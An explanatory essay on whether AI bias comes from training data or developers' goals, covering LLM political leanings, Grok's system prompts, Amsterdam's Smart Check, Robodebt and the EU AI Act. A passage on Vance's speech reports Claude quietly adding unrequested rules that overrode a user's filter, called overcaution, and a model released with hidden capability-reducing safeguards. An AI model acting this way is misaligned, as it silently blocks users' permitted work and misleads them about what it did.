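Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, came closer to isolating the effect of one stage of training. They compared the base model and the finished chatbot from each of seven developers, three Western and four Chinese, so both versions had the same pre-training. They asked about disputes between countries instead of domestic policy. In one of their 79 scenarios, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. The aircraft's country blames a navigation error, while the other says the incursion was deliberate. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably. They put 28 pairs of countries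 into the same stories, so a model that judged only the conduct would treat every pair alike.

Instead of counting answers, they read off the probability that the model gave to each letter and calculated

log-odds = ln P(China) − ln P(other country).

A score of 0 means no preference, 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and 3 means about 20 to 1. Because a model may favour whichever answer is labelled A, every question was asked twice with the countries in opposite order. If the score is 3 when China is A and 1 when China is B, the average of 2 removes the effect of the label. The models were also asked which country acted *less* justifiably, and the main results are based on the 31 scenarios in which the preferred answer usually flipped, as it should.

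| Developer and model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from odds slightly against China to odds of 18 to 1 in China's favour. Its base model was trained mainly on Chinese text but showed no clear preference, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese text alone makes a model pro-China. The models of the three Western developers (Mistral, Meta and Google) all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04.

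Six of the seven models, all but Yi, moved in the direction one would expect from where their developers are based. If each direction were a coin toss, six or more would match the prediction 8 times in 128, or 6.25% of the time. Including equally lopsided results the other way doubles that to 12.5%, which is too high to rule out luck. A test that also accounts for the size of each shift gives 3.2%, below the usual threshold of 5%.

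Two of the six are doubtful. Zhipu's "base" model behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already had some post-training. Mistral's base model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score is weak evidence of what it would normally answer. Without those two, four of five moved as expected. For the Western companies, a move away from China also isn't necessarily a move towards the company's home country. Mistral is French, yet its chatbot scored France at −1.46 when the researchers asked in English. It favoured France only when they asked in French, at +0.45.

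Forced choices can exaggerate a preference too. When Bladon and Bent let the chatbots write a sentence or two of explanation before choosing, Qwen's log-odds fell from 2.91 to 0.84, and it picked China barely more than half the time. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible cut its score by more than half on one of the two questions and by about a third on the other. But the preference extended to invented countries, with Qwen rating "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest, so it doesn't come only from news about China.

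All seven models are small enough to run on a single graphics card, and larger ones may behave differently. The study also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the topics on which Chinese developers probably take the most care over answers.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Ceron and colleagues place the match between data and model before post-training, and Bladon and Bent place the origin of bias after it. These findings can both be true because they measure different things. Ceron and colleagues measured correlation, which captures the pattern of a model's opinions but not their strength, while Bladon and Bent measured strength. Suppose a base model scores 0.1 on welfare and −0.1 on migration limits, where positive numbers mean support, and the finished chatbot scores 0.8 and −0.8. Both correlate equally well with the data, although the chatbot's opinions are eight times as strong.

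Pre-training may supply a faint political leaning that post-training amplifies, and the details of both experiments fit this reading. Ceron and colleagues found that base models give weak and inconsistent answers, and that on five of the eight issues, stances were significantly stronger in OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples than in its pre-training data. Bladon and Bent concede that their base models may have preferences that an A-or-B question doesn't reveal.

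The subject matter could also explain the difference. People on the web argue constantly about welfare and migration, and a model can learn which arguments are common. Far fewer people have written about whether Indonesia should shoot down a French aircraft, so pre-training may give a model little to learn from until later training rewards one kind of answer. Checking this would require putting both sets of questions to the same models. OLMo 3 would suit this test because its makers publish a copy from every stage of training. Bladon and Bent suggest something similar as the next step.

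### When the developer chooses the data

Even if post-training is the main source, both schools could cite the result as support, as they could with the hiring audits. OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples were the most skewed of all the datasets, with 3,289 left-leaning documents and 523 right-leaning ones. These examples are skewed data, but they also express the developer's goal, because the developer selected them to show how the model ought to behave.

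There is no exact record of the right opinion on migration, so the question that helped with hospital costs and tax credits, whether an exact record of the same quantity would remove the harm, doesn't work here. It is more useful to ask whether the developer wanted the political leaning. A company might tell its raters to reward progressive answers. It might ask only for kind and harmless answers, and find that its raters consider left-wing ones kinder. Or it might save money by copying answers from another company's chatbot, and copy that chatbot's politics too. The dataset could look the same in all three cases. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether a leaning is deliberate or a side effect, because developers don't disclose enough about their methods.

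Comparisons between companies also struggle to separate the effect of training texts from that of human raters. Researchers have asked many popular models to describe well-known political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and examined the moral judgements in the descriptions. Judgements differed between models from different parts of the world, and between languages within the same model. American models also differed in how far they favoured progressive values, roughly in line with their makers' reputations. That fits the idea that models take on their creators' worldview. But Chinese and American companies use different texts as well as different raters, and the differences between languages within a single model suggest that the texts matter.

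### xAI's instructions to Grok

A company's intention is easier to see when the company writes it down. Most chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company puts before every conversation and can change in minutes without retraining the model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had to explain several changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the line. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started to publish its prompts. In July a published version included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims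 that Grok could support well. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI deleted that instruction. In its apology the company blamed other instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and said the fault was separate from the underlying language model.

If xAI's account is right, these episodes are unusually clear evidence for the goal-centred view, because the instructions changed while the trained model stayed the same. They are less useful for explaining a mild, steady lean. xAI says individuals who broke its rules made two of the three changes, and the July instruction produced output much more extreme than anyone at the company said they wanted.

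### What newer tests find

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (November 2026) uses open-ended questions rather than multiple-choice ones. It reports which arguments eight models include in their answers, which they put first and which they develop at length. By all three measures, every model leaned socially libertarian and economically left-wing. GPT-4o opened with a libertarian argument in 67.6% of its answers on social questions and with a left-wing one in 61.1% of its answers on economic questions. For Grok 4 the figures were 58.3% and 52.3%, so it was close to even on economics.

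Other tests of Grok have given conflicting results. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), some researchers have found that it leans left, like most models, while others found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. xAI may have changed Grok between tests, and a model can appear to lean differently in a questionnaire than in an essay.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for unequal treatment of political sides instead of political opinions. They gave models the same request about two subjects from opposite sides of politics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and the right to bear arms. In one example, GPT-5.5 refused to write a general attack on Islam and offered narrower criticisms of some laws and movements instead, but it wrote a long list of harms done by Christianity. Each answer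 might be defensible alone, so a reader would have to see both to notice the difference.

A second language model then judged the answers. One score measures how evenly the tested model treats the two sides in tone and framing, and the other measures how much it helps.

| Model | Even tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
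| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after extra training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Two of xAI's models are at opposite ends of the large commercial models in how evenly they write, so knowing who owns a company isn't enough to predict this. The second score's name, "Helpfulness Consistency", is misleading because the score is an average over single answers. A model that helps one side fully and refuses the other gets 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both.

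The last two rows come from an experiment in which Phan and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B further post-training on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding balanced and helpful answers. It overtook every commercial model they tested. They used a different judge for the final scores (GPT-5.5) than in training, and they report that other judges ranked the models in the same order. The experiment shows that a developer can reduce such unevenness with fairly little training, so a company that knows about the problem and leaves it alone has made a choice, even if it never chose the original skew. The experiment doesn't show where Qwen's original unevenness came from, since post-training can change a tendency that the model picked up earlier.

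A model's leanings can also enter new data. xAI's model writes an online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. By March 2026, AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). In one politician's biography, Wikipedia neutrally reports that the politician signed something, while Grokipedia introduces the same person as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text put the probability that the author supports conservatives near zero for Wikipedia's sentence and near one for Grokipedia's. If developers train future models on such articles, an auditor may find a skew in the models' pre-training data that began with another company's decisions.

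### Vice President Vance's charge

The goal-centred view usually comes from the left, but the US vice president, JD Vance, made a version of it from the right in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. He said that the creators of nearly every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", were "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". He warned that unless they answered to the American people, they would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat" and filter what people see, as webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) reports. He called this a threat to free speech. He also wanted Congress to pass protections for speech in the age of AI, according to Semblen's comparison of news coverage, *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*.

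In *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* (2026), the journalist Parker Molloy replied that Vance had made an exception for "the one guy who's been caught doing it." Grok's history supports her point about Musk's company, but it doesn't rebut the charge against the other companies. If anything, it shows that Vance is right to worry about what a company can do to its model's answers.

Vance's conclusion needs two premises, that developers are mostly progressive and that this is why their models lean left, and the second is weaker. The models do lean left in most tests. But Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in every pre-training dataset, and found that OLMo 3 already leaned left before post-training. Grok 4 also leaned slightly left in the argument test, where it should have leaned right if the owner's politics decided the matter. A defender of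 Vance could reply that developers choose which web pages to keep, and that the skew is greatest in the post-training examples, which they control most. Both points are fair, and they make it plausible that developers' politics explain part of the lean, but they don't show that anyone intended it.

His example was Anthropic's model Claude, which he said had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. News outlets repeated this without further detail, according to Semblen. A better documented complaint of the same kind had appeared the week before. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating service, wrote that Claude had agreed to build a filter based on users' skin-tone preferences, then quietly added rules to ignore those preferences. On 27 November, Anthropic spokesman Edwin Wee Arbus responded to complaints like this, writing that Claude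 had not been trained to sabotage work, but that in long tasks it sometimes "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself". *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) recounts the exchange.

Arbus calls this overcaution, and the company says it is working to reduce it. If he is right, the behaviour is a side effect of training, not anyone's political programme. But users have some reason to doubt this. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards hidden from users and designed to make it less effective at certain tasks. The company apologised after protests. That case concerned AI research, not race or politics. But Pearl points out that the two cases differ in intent, which a user who finds unwanted changes in his code can't see.

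Supporters of Vance's charge don't always distinguish the two diagnoses either. Larry Ward, who runs a technology firm, told the radio station KTRH that "woke" programmers had given AI a directive, according to Talk Radio 1190's *Biased Bots* (2026). That explanation blames the system's goals, but he then recommended a wider variety of sources and viewpoints, which is the standard remedy for skewed data. If programmers did give AI such a directive, it could follow it just as well with more varied sources.

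### What would a neutral model be?

Since 2025, a US order on "woke AI" has required the models that federal agencies buy to be neutral, so the definition of "neutral" matters. The simplest definition, a position in the middle of the political scale, depends on the place and on who writes the test questions. A model that defends public health insurance for everyone might count as centrist in Norway and left-wing in Texas.

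Phan and colleagues prefer to judge bias by consistency. A person who hates cats, they say, isn't biased against cats if he dislikes all animals equally. A model may therefore criticise Obama harshly as long as it is equally harsh about Reagan. Like Kelly's definition of bias, this is a symmetry standard, and it has the same problem that somebody has to decide which cases are alike. If one of two politicians took bribes and the other did not, equally harsh answers would be unfair to the honest one. Their training method also needs a midpoint. A language model writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and the highest reward goes to the answer that a judge places halfway between them. If the left-leaning answer is four steps from the centre and the right-leaning one only two, the halfway point is one step left of centre.

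Encyclopedias instead use procedural rules for neutrality. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* lists eight requirements for a neutral article, including presenting all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, and not stating seriously contested claims as facts. An editor can apply such rules to a single article without comparing it to another. But the rules don't specify what the coverage should be proportional to, and the balance of views on a question may differ greatly among experts, voters and published books.

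Jonathan Stray, who studies AI and political conflict at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes letting the public judge whether an answer is neutral. Under his definition, called maximum equal approval, a neutral answer to a contested question is one that people on opposing sides approve of equally, and as much as possible.

| Answer | Approval on the left | Approval on the right |
|---|---|---|
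| Argues for abortion rights | 85% | 30% |
| Declines to discuss it | 35% | 35% |
| Gives each side's best arguments | 65% | 65% |

The second and third answers are equally balanced, but the third is the neutral one because it pleases more people on both sides. Under this definition, a model can't count as neutral just by refusing everything, as it can under definitions that look only at balance. Developers can also measure neutrality this way without knowing where the political centre lies.

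The two halves of the definition can conflict. If one answer gets approval from 70% of one side and 60% of the other, and another gets 55% from both, the second has more equal approval, but both sides prefer the first. The problem is worse for questions of fact. An accurate answer about climate change might get approval from 90% of one side and 50% of the other, while a vague one gets 60% from both. Taken literally, the definition would favour the vague answer. A developer could apply it only to questions of value, but people disagree about which questions those are. Someone also has to choose whose approval counts. If the two sides are American Democrats and Republicans, the views of Greens, or of people in other countries, would not affect the result.

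Ceron and colleagues argue that real political neutrality is impossible. A model that gave every opinion an equal chance would have to include defenses of Nazism, and a developer who excludes those has made a political choice. This is a good argument against anyone who claims to have built a model with no values, but it doesn't do much to excuse a lopsided one. A chatbot that 65% of each side approves of is less partisan than one that pleases 85% of one side and 30% of the other, even if neither is completely neutral.

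Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what their training data contains, rather than to balance it, so that outsiders can trace a model's opinions to their source. Such documentation would have helped with OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples, but it would not have revealed the instruction to protect Musk and Trump from criticism, which was in Grok's system prompt, not its training data. Users found that instruction by asking Grok for its instructions.

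## Whether harm remains when the data is corrected

One way to test the two diagnoses is to correct the data and see whether the harm goes away. Engineers call this debiasing, and the city of Amsterdam tried it on a welfare system and documented the attempt in unusual detail. Other systems have caused harm with accurate data, and some could cause harm even if they never made a mistake.

### Before, during and after training

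Engineers can correct a model at three points. Before training, they can change the data, for instance by making some examples count for more. During training, they can change how the model learns. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that adds a second model, trained to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions. The first model then learns to make predictions that reveal less about the person's group. After training, engineers can leave the model unchanged and change how people use its scores. For example, an employer might interview applicants over fifty who score at least 55 and all other applicants who score at least 60.

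Researchers have worked more on changing how classifiers are trained than on changing the data. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveys 341 publications, of which 212 cover methods that change the training, 123 the data and 56 the output, with some counted more than once.

Reweighting is a common way to change the data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, use the example of ten job applicants. Employers accepted four of the five men and two of the five women. Each record gets the weight

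weight = (share of the sex × share of the outcome) / share with both.

Half the applicants are men and 60% of applicants were accepted, so if sex made no difference, accepted men would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all applicants. They are actually 40%, so each accepted man gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

| | Applicants | Weight | Applicants × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
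| Men rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Women accepted | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women rejected | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |

After weighting, the acceptance rate is three in five for both men and women, so a model trained on these records is less likely to favor men.

Reweighting doesn't correct any individual record. Saini and colleagues illustrate this with ten firefighters who took a promotion exam. Two of them, both captains, had identical marks, but the white captain was promoted and the Hispanic captain wasn't. Reweighting gives their records weights of 0.84 and 0.6, and the model still learns that one deserved promotion and the other did not.

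Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, criticises most debiasing methods for trying to shrink a measured gap without identifying its cause. An employer may suspect that prejudice influenced past hiring but not know which CVs it affected, so equalising the totals would help the applicants who were treated unfairly only by luck. The gap can also shrink because one group is treated worse. If a model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women, engineers can equalise the rates by wrongly rejecting 20% of the men, which helps nobody. None of the 14 data professionals whom Weerts interviewed in Dutch public and semi-public organisations used these methods, and several were reluctant to.

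The methods can still achieve their designers' aims. On eleven datasets, Saini and colleagues compared weights from the formula with weights that a program found by trial and error. The trial-and-error weights often balanced fairness and accuracy better, but how much better depended on the measure of fairness. They worked best when the aim was to give each group the same share of favourable decisions.

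### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks over the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. During an investigation, the money may arrive late. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would eventually take over the caseworker's first look. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding real errors, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

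Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which three news organisations investigated together. The city had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child-benefit fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam consulted outside experts, chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and gave the journalists several versions of it. Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 details about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

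Amsterdam decided that wrongful investigations should fall equally on all groups, so it measured the share of each group that its model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Measuring the share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged would have shown the opposite bias, with 39.6% for the Dutch and 33.3% for the others.

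In the city's May 2022 test on recent applications, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city then tested its caseworkers too, and their mistakes disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals.

The team reweighted the training data by nationality. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other cases. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The team did not try to correct other gaps. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap grew after the reweighting.

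The city now thought its model, Smart Check, was fair. In *Researchworthiness*, a public entry about the project in the Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city also expected the model to choose cases better than its staff did. In mid-2023, it ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model.

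Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also changed direction, and it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The makeup of the training data explains the extra flags. More than half the cases in it had deserved investigation, but caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If half the cases deserve investigation, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If only 7% deserve it, and nothing else differs, those odds shrink to 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.1 to 1. An applicant at the threshold would then have about a 9% chance of deserving investigation, instead of 56%. A higher threshold could have prevented the extra flags.

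Lighthouse Reports couldn't identify what caused the change in direction, and some of the change may be due to chance. Suppose equal numbers of men and women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 200 people. A 22% gap would mean that 110 of them were women and 90 were men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about one time in six.

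Supporters of the data-centred view can fairly object that Amsterdam never properly corrected its data. The city changed how much each record counted, but the records still came from people officials had chosen to investigate. It also admitted that its staff were partly subjective in judging what deserved investigation. Weerts says that correcting data like this usually requires a new set of cases chosen at random. The pilot is good evidence that passing a fairness test doesn't guarantee fairness in use, but weaker evidence that better data wouldn't have solved the problem.

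The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted perhaps another twelve months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing after a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own tests had found them biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision to accept bias.

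### Why welfare recipients objected

In March 2022, two months before Amsterdam measured the model's bias, the city's Participation Council asked it to abandon the project. The council is a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It had persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but it didn't think a better list of variables would solve the problem. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, published on the city's openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the model, which understates its opposition to the project.

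Council member Anke van der Vliet said possible discrimination was one of the group's reasons. She and other advocates also wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the burden of documenting every change in people's lives, and officials' distrust of people on welfare. Correcting Smart Check's data would not have addressed these other problems.

A model that never made mistakes would have resolved part of the objection. Out of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent, but caseworkers might flag 70. If the model flagged only the fraudulent ones, 40 fewer people would be investigated, which would benefit people who can't afford a late payment. The council could accept that and still think the city was spending its money on the wrong problem.

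### When better data would help

Three other cases put more pressure on the data-centred view, though better data would have made some difference in each.

The first example is police face recognition. Companies narrowed their programs' racial gaps after *Gender Shades*, so a program that is equally accurate for everyone is plausible. Suppose it produces one false match for every 1,000 faces. If police scan 30,000 faces in a mostly Black district and 10,000 elsewhere, they will get 30 false matches in that district and 10 elsewhere. Better training photographs might halve both numbers, but the ratio would still be three to one because it depends on where police put the cameras.

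If face recognition were perfectly accurate, false matches would disappear, but police could also identify everyone at a protest. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, therefore rejects police use of the technology "whether it is fully accurate or not" (Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). Miceli and colleagues also worry that accurate software could be misused. Police can answer that the same software helps them find dangerous suspects. Even with better training data, people would still have to weigh that benefit against the risk of misuse.

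In November 2026 British inspectors reported that the algorithm police use to search stored images was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. They also found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead and not evidence, and that police had kept custody pictures they should have deleted. Better training photographs could help with the algorithm's errors, but the other problems call for training the police and deleting the pictures.

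The case of the British school-leaving grades of 2020 is less clear-cut. The authorities wanted to bring teachers' grades down to the level of earlier years, and a model adjusted them to fit each school's past results. Stinson explains that if a school had usually failed a certain share of its pupils, the model would fail the same share again, starting from the bottom of the class. Some pupils whose teachers had given them the top grade, A*, ended up with a C and lost places at elite universities.

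Keeping national results stable didn't require this method. Suppose two schools each have 100 pupils, and teachers at each school propose 30 top grades. In earlier years the first school had 30 and the second had 10, and the authorities want 40 in total again. They could give each school 20, or give the first 30 and the second 10. Both options meet the national aim with the same data, but only the second option penalizes pupils for their school's record.

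More complete records of past results wouldn't have helped a gifted pupil at the second school, but evidence about the pupil would have, if the model had let it outweigh the school's history. The best evidence would have been the exam itself, so missing data did contribute to the harm, even though the authorities' data were reasonably good. But as long as the authorities insisted on the same national total of top grades, giving one to a pupil would have meant taking it from another. After protests, the government replaced the adjusted grades with the teachers' grades and gave up the aim of stable results.

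Australia's Robodebt scheme didn't use a trained model. Between 2015 and 2019 the government looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often didn't show when people had earned the money. The government divided the total evenly across the recorded period of work and demanded repayment if the averages implied an overpayment.

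Suppose a woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing and correctly claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The tax records show only her employer and her income for the whole year, $20,800, which averages $800 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight, someone earning $800 should get only $150. A calculation based on her average income therefore shows an overpayment of $350 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or $4,550 in total, although she owes nothing.

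A more accurate annual total would have produced the same false debt. Payslips would have prevented it by showing what she earned in each fortnight. Officials used to ask employers for such details, but the scheme saved staff time by leaving people to find their own records, sometimes years later. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated this way.

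In both the exam case and Robodebt, more accurate data on the same quantity (a school's past results or a person's annual income) would have changed little. Data on a different quantity could have prevented much of the harm, but somebody had to decide that it was worth collecting. Robodebt is the stronger case for the goal-centred view, because the government could have obtained the missing records but chose a cheaper method. It does not prove that the aim of recovering overpayments was wrong, since officials could have pursued that aim lawfully with payslips.

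### Dividing the blame

When a harm requires both unequal records and a badly chosen target, it may be impossible to say how much each contributed. In a simplified example based on the hospital software that used cost as a sign of illness, the harm is 100 if hospitals spent less on one group of patients than on others who were equally ill and the software predicts cost. The harm is zero if either condition is absent.

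| | Software predicts illness | Software predicts cost |
|---|---|---|
| Past spending was equal | 0 | 0 |
| Past spending was unequal | 0 | 100 |

When unequal spending and a target other than illness together cause 100 units of harm, equalizing spending would remove all 100, so unequal spending seems responsible for 100% of the harm. Switching the target to illness would also remove all 100, so the target seems responsible for 100% too, and the shares add up to 200%. If spending is equal and the target is illness to begin with, introducing either fault alone does no harm, so the shares add up to zero.

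The shares of blame can be made to add up to 100% by introducing the faults one at a time and blaming each for the harm that appears when it is added. If unequal spending comes first, no harm appears until the software starts predicting cost, so the choice of target gets all the blame. In the other order, unequal spending gets all of it. Averaging the two orders gives each fault 50%. Economists use this method, called the Shapley value, to divide the gains from cooperation. The convention is reasonable, but the 50% comes from the decision to count both orders equally, so further study of the hospitals could not confirm or refute that figure.

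The percentages also change if one fault causes some harm on its own. Suppose unequal spending causes 20 units of harm even when the software predicts illness, because patients who can't afford to see a doctor are diagnosed less often. Equal spending would then remove 100 units and predicting illness would remove 80, so the shares add up to 180%. The averaging method attributes 60% of the harm to unequal spending and 40% to the choice of target.

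Real estimates have the same difficulty. The racial gap in American tax audits, for example, has been split in conflicting ways. A figure such as "79% of the bias comes from the data" therefore means little unless the researchers state what they held fixed and what they changed.

Experiments can still distinguish the two causes by showing that each is necessary, as changing the target did in the tax simulations. This also doesn't settle who is morally to blame. If hospitals had underserved a group for decades and a company knew this when it chose cost as the target, both could be fully to blame, because responsibility doesn't have to add up to 100% either.

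### Choosing what to change

Someone who wants to reduce the harm will often find it more useful to ask which cause is cheaper or faster to change, or which change would last longer. In the hospital example, giving the software a new target is the faster remedy if somebody has already recorded patients' illnesses. Making spending on patients equal would take much longer, but it would also help patients the software is never used on.

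A cheaper remedy may not last as long. Suppose reweighting the training data costs €50,000 and removes 60 units of harm in a year, then stops working because the applicants have changed. Giving the model a new target costs €300,000 and removes 90 units a year for ten years. Reweighting costs about €830 per unit of harm removed, and the new target about €330. The new target is better value, but an office with only €50,000 this year may sensibly start with reweighting.

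The main practical objection to the goal-centred view is that purposes are harder to change than datasets. An engineer can reweight records in an afternoon, while a new purpose may require a vote, a budget or a different law. Some of the professionals Weerts interviewed had little freedom to choose even the target variable, because their organisations had already chosen it or no better one was available. Others complained that the people who ordered the system hadn't defined its purpose clearly enough. The national welfare system also constrained Amsterdam. A spokesperson told the journalists that it "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish".

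This is a good reason for engineers to correct the data they control, but it doesn't show that the data caused the harm. Data are also harder to change than it implies. Weerts reports that collecting new variables is often very expensive. Checking whether officials judge cases fairly may require several of them to repeat the same investigation, and it can take years to learn whether job-search help worked. If the target is correlated with a protected characteristic, removing some input variables won't prevent a learned model from reproducing the pattern. In that case, Weerts writes, the only algorithmic alternative is a new model with a different target.

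Stopping a system can be quicker than correcting it. Groot Wassink ended Smart Check with an announcement, after the team had spent years trying to make it fair. But ending it didn't change the purpose it had served, and Amsterdam's caseworkers went on looking for the same errors. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts says that a fraud algorithm should be possible in some cases "if you really do it right", but that the expense raises the question of whether governments should spend the money on preventing fraud instead.

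Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a model could also be biased, and might miss the people the city knows least about. But wrongly flagging someone would do less damage, since they might get an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of a visit from an investigator.

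## How laws and governments have defined the problem

Amsterdam could end Smart Check itself because the city owned the system. A government that wants other organisations to change their systems has to tell them what to do, and its instructions depend on what it thinks went wrong. If it thinks the data are at fault, it can order companies to check them. If it thinks a system does harm however good its data are, it can ban the system. If it thinks developers build their politics into their products, it can refuse to buy them. The European Union and the United States have tried all of these since 2024. The United States also has an older rule about unequal results, which the federal government is now abandoning.

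### Europe's duty to examine data

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that sort job applicants, assess students or decide who gets public benefits. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name. An employer or agency that uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties.

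The current text of Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must then take appropriate measures against any they find. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. A company that trained a hiring model on data with very few older workers would have to identify that gap and address it.

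The article goes a little beyond the data-centred view by also requiring providers to consider their design choices and their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". If a software company sold the shop chain a model that predicts how long each applicant will stay, it would have to consider its assumption that length of stay measures how good an employee is, and somebody might then question that assumption.

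Article 10 judges data against the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines. If a company says its model is for finding people who will stay, months in the job measure that directly, and accurate records of them may well be good enough. The article can therefore help with the narrow goal-centred complaint, that somebody chose a poor proxy, but it does little about the wide one, that the purpose itself is harmful.

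Article 10 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that sells a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 10 by leaving the design largely unchanged, which gives it a reason not to improve a biased program.

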